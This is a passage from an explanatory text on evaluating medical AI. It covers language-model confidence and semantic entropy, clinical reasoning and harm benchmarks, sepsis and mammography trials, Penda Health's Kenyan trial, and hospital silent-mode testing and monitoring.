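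Confidence is harder to score from word probabilities when the answer is free text. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and look undecided, even though both terms name the same diagnosis. After writing a wrong diagnosis, it may also assign the next words a probability close to 1 because they fit what came before. Developers also don't always release the probabilities, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models.

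### Confidence the model states

A simpler approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence. When Bentegeac and colleagues did this, all nine models typically gave ratings above 80 out of 100, whether their answers were right or wrong. The AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones by these ratings was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The model generates the rating as text, and nothing forces it to match the token probabilities.

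Newer models do better. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its own answers. The table shows results for four of the six models.

| | Correct answers | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
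| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

The error also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of a few points by chance, so the gap between the top two models is little evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

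As with risk scores, good calibration alone doesn't make the ratings useful, since a model could give every answer the same rating and still be well calibrated.

The models in these medical tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. More recent evidence comes from outside medicine. On the general questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was 76% accurate with a calibration error of about 7 points, similar to GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had an error of 34 points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving open problems in geometry. Its estimates ranked the 87 problems it attempted with an AUROC of 0.71. It had chosen only problems it gave at least a 50% chance, and that narrow range may have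 made the ranking harder. Recent models therefore seem able to predict to some extent what they can solve, but these results don't establish that they can do so for questions about patients.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A simple version, which *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes, works as follows:

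1. Ask the same question ten times, with the model's randomness setting switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Usually a second model does this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Work out each group's share of the ten answers and calculate −(sum of share × ln share).

Suppose the question is about a patient who is suddenly short of breath. Of ten answers, six name a clot in the lung, in different words such as "PE" and "pulmonary embolism", three name pneumonia and one names heart failure. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or 0.90.

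| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name a clot | 0 |
| Six name a clot, three pneumonia, one heart failure | 0.90 |
| Ten different diagnoses | 2.30 |

Without the grouping step, six ways of writing "clot" would count as six different opinions.

An entropy of zero shows only that the model's answers are consistent. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered a question five times and made the same mistake each time, so the entropy was zero. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing, but it can't reveal an error the model has learned firmly, which is the kind most likely to persuade a doctor.

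With that exception, semantic entropy is a fairly good signal. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that it performed best overall among the signals compared on clinical questions from several specialties, and that it worked well even for a small Llama model. It requires the model to generate several answers to every question.

Entropy is less informative for long answers. Two full treatment plans almost never mean exactly the same thing, so each of the ten may form its own group, and the entropy is then 2.30 whether the plans nearly agree or contradict each other. One remedy is to test smaller pieces. *Reverse Probing* (2026) had a model explain each sentence of a clinical summary ten times and compared the explanations, which would require 200 explanations for a summary of 20 sentences.

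The second model can also group answers wrongly, and users can't easily see why it put two answers together. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) instead turn each answer into a point in a mathematical space where similar meanings are close together, then look for clusters. This worked about as well, and the clusters are easier to inspect. But sentences that differ only by the word "not" can be close together in such a space, which would be a serious problem for advice about whether to give a drug.

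### Agreement among models and with cited sources

Asking several models can reveal an error that only one of them makes. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, ChatGPT named the right diagnosis first in nine of 15 cases, Gemini in 12 and Grok in 13. In nine cases, at least one model was wrong. These totals imply that at least two models were right in 13 or 14 cases, so a majority vote would have done about as well as Grok alone. A doctor who treated any disagreement as a warning would have had to look again at eight or nine of the 15 children. Comparing models also can't reveal an error that they all share, which is a weakness of the coloured warning light tested in Pakistan.

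Checking sources differs from the other tests because it compares the answer with evidence from outside the models. A person or another model splits the answer into claims, reads the passage cited for each and judges whether the passage supports it. This catches invented references and claims that go further than the evidence. It doesn't show that a guideline is outdated, that a trial studied a different kind of patient, or that the search missed an important study.

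Tools that cite medical literature don't necessarily give better answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models may have had an advantage, since their training data may have included some exam questions and OpenAI, GPT-5.2's developer, created one of the tests. A doctor can still check a cited answer more easily than an uncited one.

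These signals can all fail at once. Suppose a new guideline halves the dose of a drug for patients with weak kidneys, but most of a model's training text gives the old dose. The model outputs the old dose with a token probability near 100% and a stated confidence of 95%, and gives the same dose in ten out of ten repeated runs. A second model also gives the old dose, and the old guideline, which is still online, supports it. To find the error, someone has to compare the answer with the current guideline or test the model beforehand on questions whose answers have recently changed.

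### The study of 21 models

Tests with known answers matter more for language models than any confidence signal attached to a single answer, but exam questions cover only part of a doctor's work. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question in a prenatal diagnosis exam correctly, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician.

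In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. The models worked through each case in stages, starting with the differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms), followed by tests, a final diagnosis and management. The questions asked for every option that applied, and a response counted as failed unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. Failure rates for differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

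The failure rates overstate how much weaker the models were at differential diagnosis. A response on the physician Peter Attia's website points out that, with partial credit, their accuracy on this task was about 75%. That is compatible with the failure rates, because a model that judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time gets the whole list right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the other 82%. Accuracy on final diagnosis and management was about 85% to 95%.

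Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate can't show this, because a list fails whether it has one diagnosis too many or one too few.

The paper also proposes a new score meant to reward balanced performance. It plots a model's accuracy on five tasks as the corners of a pentagon and divides the area by that of a perfect pentagon, which is the same as averaging the products of neighbouring accuracies. The models scored from 0.64 to 0.78, while their overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 90%, and the paper interprets the wider spread as a sign that overall accuracy misses important differences. But the score of a model that is equally accurate on all five tasks is its accuracy squared, and squaring 81% and 90% gives 0.66 and 0.81. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from the squaring. The score also barely drops when performance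 is unbalanced. A model with 100% on four tasks and 50% on the fifth averages 90% and scores 0.80, while one with 90% on all five scores 0.81.

The website calls the results "a baseline, not a ceiling" because the researchers had switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, which doctors would normally use. Without these tools, the models would score lower. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García praises the study's design but notes that medical students scored the answers and that the models may have seen the published cases in training. Familiarity with the cases would raise the models' scores.

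No doctors worked through the same cases, so the study can't show whether doctors would have produced better lists. The response on Attia's website cites research in which o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, matched or beat physicians in six experiments. The model's advantage was greatest in early triage, when the least information is available. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are weakest at the start of a case, although the tasks and scoring differed.

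Others draw the opposite conclusion about supervision. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an August essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that AI alone may soon give better care than AI with a doctor checking it. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians on 302 of them. Models also did best at final diagnosis in Rao and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results are compatible. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. One of them runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

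### Severity of harm and omissions

An accuracy score counts a harmless error and a fatal one equally. The NOHARM study instead assessed how much harm a model's advice could do in 100 clinical cases, using a benchmark developed by 29 physicians. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that advice had the potential for severe harm 8.9% of the time with GPT-5.5, the best model, and 24.5% with Llama 4 Maverick, the worst. These figures are based on judgements of written advice, not on injuries to patients. The study's first version, from December 2025, found that the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians, and attributed roughly three-quarters of the models' errors to omissions.

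*Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* reports a much more reassuring result, with no dangerous answers in 162 gradings of surgical cases. But six models answered three cases each, so there were only 18 answers, each graded nine times. Even if 15% of a model's answers were dangerous, 18 answers would all be safe about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with NOHARM's 8.9%.

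Sorting errors by type helps show which ones a clinic could easily catch. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, 13.1% of 804 case evaluations found a critical error. These errors included misjudging the severity of hearing loss (5.1%), inventing or misreporting a test result (4.1%), and confusing the left and right ears (2.4%). A clinic could catch many left–right errors by comparing the answer with the patient's record, but only someone who knew what to look for would notice a missed warning sign (1.2%).

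Evaluators can measure omissions only if they decide in advance what a good answer must contain. *HealthBench Professional* does this for tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as questions about a patient's care. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation, and an answer fails a criterion if it omits the required information. A high total score can still hide a serious omission, as when an answer about a patient with a head injury meets nine of ten criteria but fails to mention that the patient takes a blood thinner. A hospital should therefore report missed vital items separately.

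Language models can differ greatly in how often they leave out important information. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested how models answer questions about X-ray and scan reports. All of them explained medical terms almost perfectly, but on questions about how certain a diagnosis was, GPT-4o mini left out something important in 30.2% of answers and Grok in 0.2%. A test of vocabulary alone would not have shown this difference.

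### Rewording and missing information

Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't test whether a different wording would change its answer. An evaluation should describe each patient in several equivalent ways and measure how often the recommendation changes, as the decision flip rate does for retrained risk models. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites tests on 2,400 real cases in which models were sensitive to both the order and the amount of clinical information.

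Irrelevant text can also sway language models. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The patients were the same, so the advertisement changed roughly one recommendation in eight, or more if it also led some responses away from the drug.

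Real cases often lack a vital fact, and a good answer then identifies what is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in two ways with 500 exam questions. They first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The models' stated confidence barely changed, which the researchers considered a failure. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have fallen little.

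In the second, harder test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often each model chose it.

| | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with stated confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16% | 83% |

GPT-5 declined to answer less often than GPT-4o, but it stated lower confidence in its wrong answers. Its average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%. Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, but its token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options. Both measures were close to 90% for GPT-4o, so token probabilities would have shown that Llama 3 was guessing but would not have revealed GPT-4o's mistakes.

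These figures probably overstate the problem. The questions still contained all the information needed to answer them, and only the correct option was missing, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate choice than "insufficient information". A model that knew the answer might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

A fairer test would use pairs of cases, one complete and one missing a decisive finding. For example, both cases might describe a patient who needs a drug that the kidneys clear, but only the first would include the patient's kidney function. The model's response should be a dose in the first case and a request for the kidney result in the second. Evaluators need to score both, because a model that always responded with a request for more information would pass every incomplete case but be no use to the doctor in the complete ones.

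## Whether patients do better when the model is used

An accurate model that clinicians use sensibly can still leave patients no better off. A sepsis alert, for example, helps a patient only if several things are true:

- A nurse or doctor sees the alert.
- They believe it enough to act on it.
- The action, such as giving antibiotics sooner, works for this patient.
- They would not have done the same thing just as early without the alert.

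In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year, a model flags 600 of them. Doctors are already treating 300 of the 600. Staff act on the alert for 200 of the other 300, and earlier treatment saves one in 50 of those, so the model saves four lives. Raising its sensitivity from 60% to 70% would save less than one more life if the other proportions stayed the same. Getting staff to act on the alerts for all 300 untreated patients would save two more. Net benefit calculations assume that alerts lead to treatment patients wouldn't otherwise have received, and that this treatment helps them.

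### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also lead doctors to make worse decisions while its predictions stay accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But their tumours also respond better to it, so these are the patients it would have helped most.

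An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but makes no difference for those with slow-growing ones. The model was trained on records of patients who all had radiotherapy, and the hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
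|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. Doctors would see that the patients predicted to do badly did do badly, and might trust the model more.

The model predicts that 40% of these patients will survive, but only 20% do, so a calibration check would detect a problem. But the hospital might mistake this for ordinary drift and recalibrate. The model would then predict 20% survival, matching the results, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

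Good calibration after a model comes into use doesn't show that the model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both on the old records and on patients treated with its help only if using it made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where the change had no effect.

A model's AUROC can fall because using the model helps patients. Suppose that, without a certain drug, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients die. Doctors then use a model to identify the high-risk patients and give them the drug, and deaths in that group fall to 15. The AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' death rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might switch off the model, even though using it had prevented 15 deaths.

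The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that case, the AUROC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even when treatment effects were moderate. The paper doesn't document this happening at a real hospital, so nobody knows how common it is. The danger seems greatest when a prediction of a poor outcome leads to less treatment. Doctors use some scores this way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

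### Comparing care with and without a model

An accurate model doesn't necessarily help patients, so researchers have to compare patients treated with and without it. The easiest way is to compare patients before and after a hospital starts using the model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) did this for COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses to possible sepsis, using data from 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. The in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. But the study began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and other changes during those months could have contributed to the fall.

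The longer a study runs, the more its results can reflect other changes in hospital care. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compares patients from 2011 to 2019 with patients from 2019 to 2024. The share admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, but much else about hospital care changes in 13 years. The researchers also used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and checks whether outcomes departed from it when the model was introduced. This method can account for steady improvement, but not for another change, such as a new antibiotic policy, that starts at about the same time.

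An alert can also change who is diagnosed with sepsis. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If the alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 more patients with milder cases, all of whom would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 16% even though the same number of patients die.

Some studies instead compare alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't. TREWS, another sepsis model, monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, and treats this as evidence that the alert helped. It may have, but staff may also be slower to respond when a ward is overstretched, or when a patient has confusing symptoms or is already dying of something else. Those patients would be more likely to die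 regardless of the alert.

In a staggered introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the model, but in a random order. Researchers can compare hospitals that have it with hospitals still waiting in the same month. But most of the results with the model come from later months, so the analysis can give a wrong answer if some hospitals were already improving faster than others. Sánchez describes a stroke trial that used this design at only four specialist centres, so one unusual centre could sway the result.

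Randomising individual patients keeps time trends from biasing the comparison, because both groups get care in the same period. But the same doctor may treat patients in both groups. A doctor who learns from the alerts to order blood cultures sooner may do so for everyone, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Alerts could also draw nurses away from patients in the comparison group, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

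Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour randomising clinicians, so that some have the model and others don't. This limits the spillover but requires more patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. The planners of a Kenyan trial with this design assumed that 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 patients with unrelated results.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

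A few sepsis alerts have been tested in randomised trials, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. One covered 598 patients with sepsis at a single emergency department. An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over 28 days, the median patient spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Patients care about time alive and out of hospital, but the trial can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the message.

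The other trial, at a Thai hospital, tested a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Doctors there already treated patients quickly, so even a very accurate model could save little time.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove any bias the studies share. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 mostly retrospective studies of machine learning alerts and found inconsistent evidence that the alerts improved patient outcomes.

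### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening has much larger trials. In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with the Transpara software. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read exams that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read exams it scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

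Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The table also includes detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis.

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
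| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that screening with the software was not much worse than ordinary screening, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the software narrowly met that limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best estimate, but the difference is about 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance.

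The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. The software group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have found the rest a round or two earlier, which could save lives. But some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating those would not help the women. The rise in sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities, because sensitivity would still have risen to 78% if all the extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

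MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use this software to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers. It tested one product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so a programme with less experienced ones might get different results.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer can choose to open, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

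*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

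A different team led a later randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. This occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

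After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Adjusting for such imbalances is reasonable, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

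Other results from the trial suggest why patients may not have benefited more from the tool. Kenyan family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. There was also little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool.

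The comparison may understate the tool's effect. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a software error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Many of them had probably used an earlier version, which Penda introduced in 2024.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. They estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. Their conclusion that the tool was safe also needs some caution, because the 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it are too few to rule out a rare harm.

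### The review of 1,357 devices

Few medical AI products have been tested in trials that measure whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, although their table classifies four of those trials as retrospective. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

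The search could easily have missed trials. The researchers found registered trials by following links in the FDA's summaries of the devices. Companies write those summaries when they apply for authorisation, so a trial that started later or that a university ran on its own may not appear. The researchers also searched a database of medical papers for product names combined with words such as "mortality", but many papers don't name the product in the abstract.

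MASAI seems to be one of the trials that Lehnen and colleagues missed in their review. They describe Transpara as FDA-approved, and MASAI is a registered trial, but its final abstract does not name the software. The review also lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States.

An earlier count found far more prospective studies among fewer devices. Of 521 devices, researchers had validated 148 prospectively and 22 in randomised trials (Medical Xpress, 2024). The count of 34 prospective studies is therefore much too low. The figure of three for trials focused on patient outcomes is probably too low as well, although the earlier studies don't contradict it because they tested accuracy. Even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 2% of the devices in the later count would have had such a trial.

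### When an outcome trial is unnecessary

Running an outcome trial for every device would be impractical, and many devices don't need one. If software does the same job as an existing test, and trials have already shown that acting on that test helps patients, evidence that the software is as accurate may be enough. For example, a program that measures tumours as accurately as a radiologist does, but faster, shouldn't change anyone's treatment.

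Trials are also slow compared with software development. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on stored mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a later version gave it to 93.5%. Requiring a new outcome trial for each version would keep radiologists on older software for years. Comparing versions on stored images, then checking recall rates and interval cancers once the new version is in use, seems a sensible compromise.

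This argument is weaker when more sensitive software finds a different kind of disease. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial of software that points out growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the gain came from small adenomas, which are less likely to become cancer than large ones. Earlier evidence that removing adenomas prevents cancer may therefore overstate the value of finding these extra ones, and the trial didn't measure cancer cases or deaths.

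The argument also fails for a model that changes who gets treated, as in the radiotherapy example, because no earlier trial has tested the new way of choosing patients. And it holds only if clinicians respond to the software as they did to the old test, which is doubtful given automation bias and ignored alerts.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want manufacturers to run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after authorisation. That number might be enough when bad outcomes are common. But with a failure rate of 2%, as at Penda, a trial of that size could reliably detect an improvement only if the rate fell to about 0.6% or lower, so a blanket rule would produce many inconclusive trials. We would probably learn more from a few very large trials, like the new one of breast screening in England. Hospital groups that introduce a model one site at a time could also randomise the order, making the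 rollout a stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost.

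## Checks before and during use, and what regulators require

Few models have been shown in a trial to improve patient outcomes, so most hospitals have to rely on weaker evidence when deciding whether to use one. They can gather much of that evidence from their own patients. Some measurements are reliable only before any clinician has seen the model's output, so the order of the checks matters.

### From a defined decision to routine use

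For a sepsis alert, a hospital could proceed like this:

1. Define the decision and who makes it. "Predict sepsis" is too vague to test. "Should the charge nurse examine this patient within 30 minutes?" tells the hospital which patients to include, how early an alert has to come and whose time a false alert takes up.
2. Fix the pass marks, which are the results the model must reach before it moves on to each later step.
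3. Run the model in silent mode, on live local patients, with its output hidden from the staff treating them.
4. Test the display with nurses and doctors, using cases in which the model is sometimes wrong.
5. Pilot the alert on one or two wards.
6. Extend it to other wards and keep monitoring it.

A hospital that sets its pass marks after seeing the results can usually find a measure that the model passes. At Tufts Medicine, the sepsis model looked much better counted by stay than hour by hour, and a committee that had already paid for the software would be tempted to quote the better figure. These are some invented pass marks for the alert:

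| Step | Pass mark | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Sensitivity of at least 55%, and more than 10% of flagged stays correct | Adjust the threshold or recalibrate, then test on new patients |
| Display test | Nurses catch at least as many sepsis cases when the model misses them as they do without it | Redesign the display |
| Pilot | Nurses examine 80% of flagged patients within 30 minutes, with no more than two alerts per nurse per shift | Change who gets the alert, or stop |

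The 10% mark follows from setting the decision threshold to allow nine false alarms for each true one, and the limit on alerts depends on staffing. A model's benefit also depends on current care. If nurses already recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time, a model that finds 60% adds little unless it finds patients the nurses miss.

### Silent mode and the size of a local test

A silent run can reveal problems that a test on stored records misses. For example, a stored record may show a lactate result at 2 p.m., when the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory didn't report it until 3:30. A test on that record could let the model use the result 90 minutes before anyone had it. In a silent run, the model has only the data that has arrived, including any results in the wrong units.

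Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because researchers who watch the scores as they appear may see a very high one for a patient whom nobody is treating. The hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the scores in real time and, if so, when that person has to warn the ward.

The length of the run depends mostly on how rare the condition is. To estimate sensitivity within a given margin, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many patients who have the condition:

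cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital would need 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05², or 369, sepsis cases. At Tufts, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so collecting that many cases at the same rate would take 369 ÷ 0.033, or about 11,200, stays.

| Margin of error | Sepsis cases needed | Encounters needed |
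|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 93 | about 2,800 |
| 5 points | 369 | about 11,200 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | about 31,100 |

A hospital with 3,000 encounters a month would reach 11,200 in just under four months, but that is still too few to judge performance in small groups of patients. A group with a tenth of the cases would have 37, and the margin of error for its sensitivity would be 16 percentage points.

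A pass mark can require an even larger test. Suppose the hospital wants to be confident that sensitivity is above 55%, so it requires the whole 95% interval to be above that figure. With 369 cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail about half the time, because about half of all such samples give an estimate below 60%, which puts the lower end of the interval below 55%. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 750 cases, or some 23,000 encounters.

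A small hospital with 2,000 encounters a year would need more than five years to collect 369 cases on its own. It could instead pool results with similar hospitals, or estimate sensitivity from several years of stored records and use a short silent run to check that the data arrive correctly.

### Testing the display and running a pilot

The silent run also provides examples of the model's real mistakes, which are better material for the display test than invented errors. Nurses and doctors can work through some of these cases with the model's output and others without it, mixed with cases the model got right. The hospital can then see whether staff follow wrong alerts and whether a low score leads them to overlook a sick patient.

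A pilot can reveal problems on a working ward, such as alerts going to a nurse who has just finished a shift or a night team with nobody free to respond. But a pilot covering 500 encounters would include only about 17 patients with sepsis, too few to show whether the alert saves lives. If the pilot goes well, a stepped-wedge rollout to the remaining wards would provide better evidence.

### What to monitor

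Dataset shift can make a model perform worse even if its code hasn't changed. The earliest signs appear in the input data, but the most important ones take much longer to appear.

| What to watch | How soon a problem shows | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, unusual or wrongly scaled inputs | Hours | The laboratory has introduced a new test |
| Alert rate | Days or weeks | A flu season |
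| Overrides, when staff dismiss an alert | Weeks | A run of borderline cases |
| Calibration and sensitivity | Months | Clinicians have acted on the alerts |
| Results in each patient group | A year or more | Chance, in small groups |

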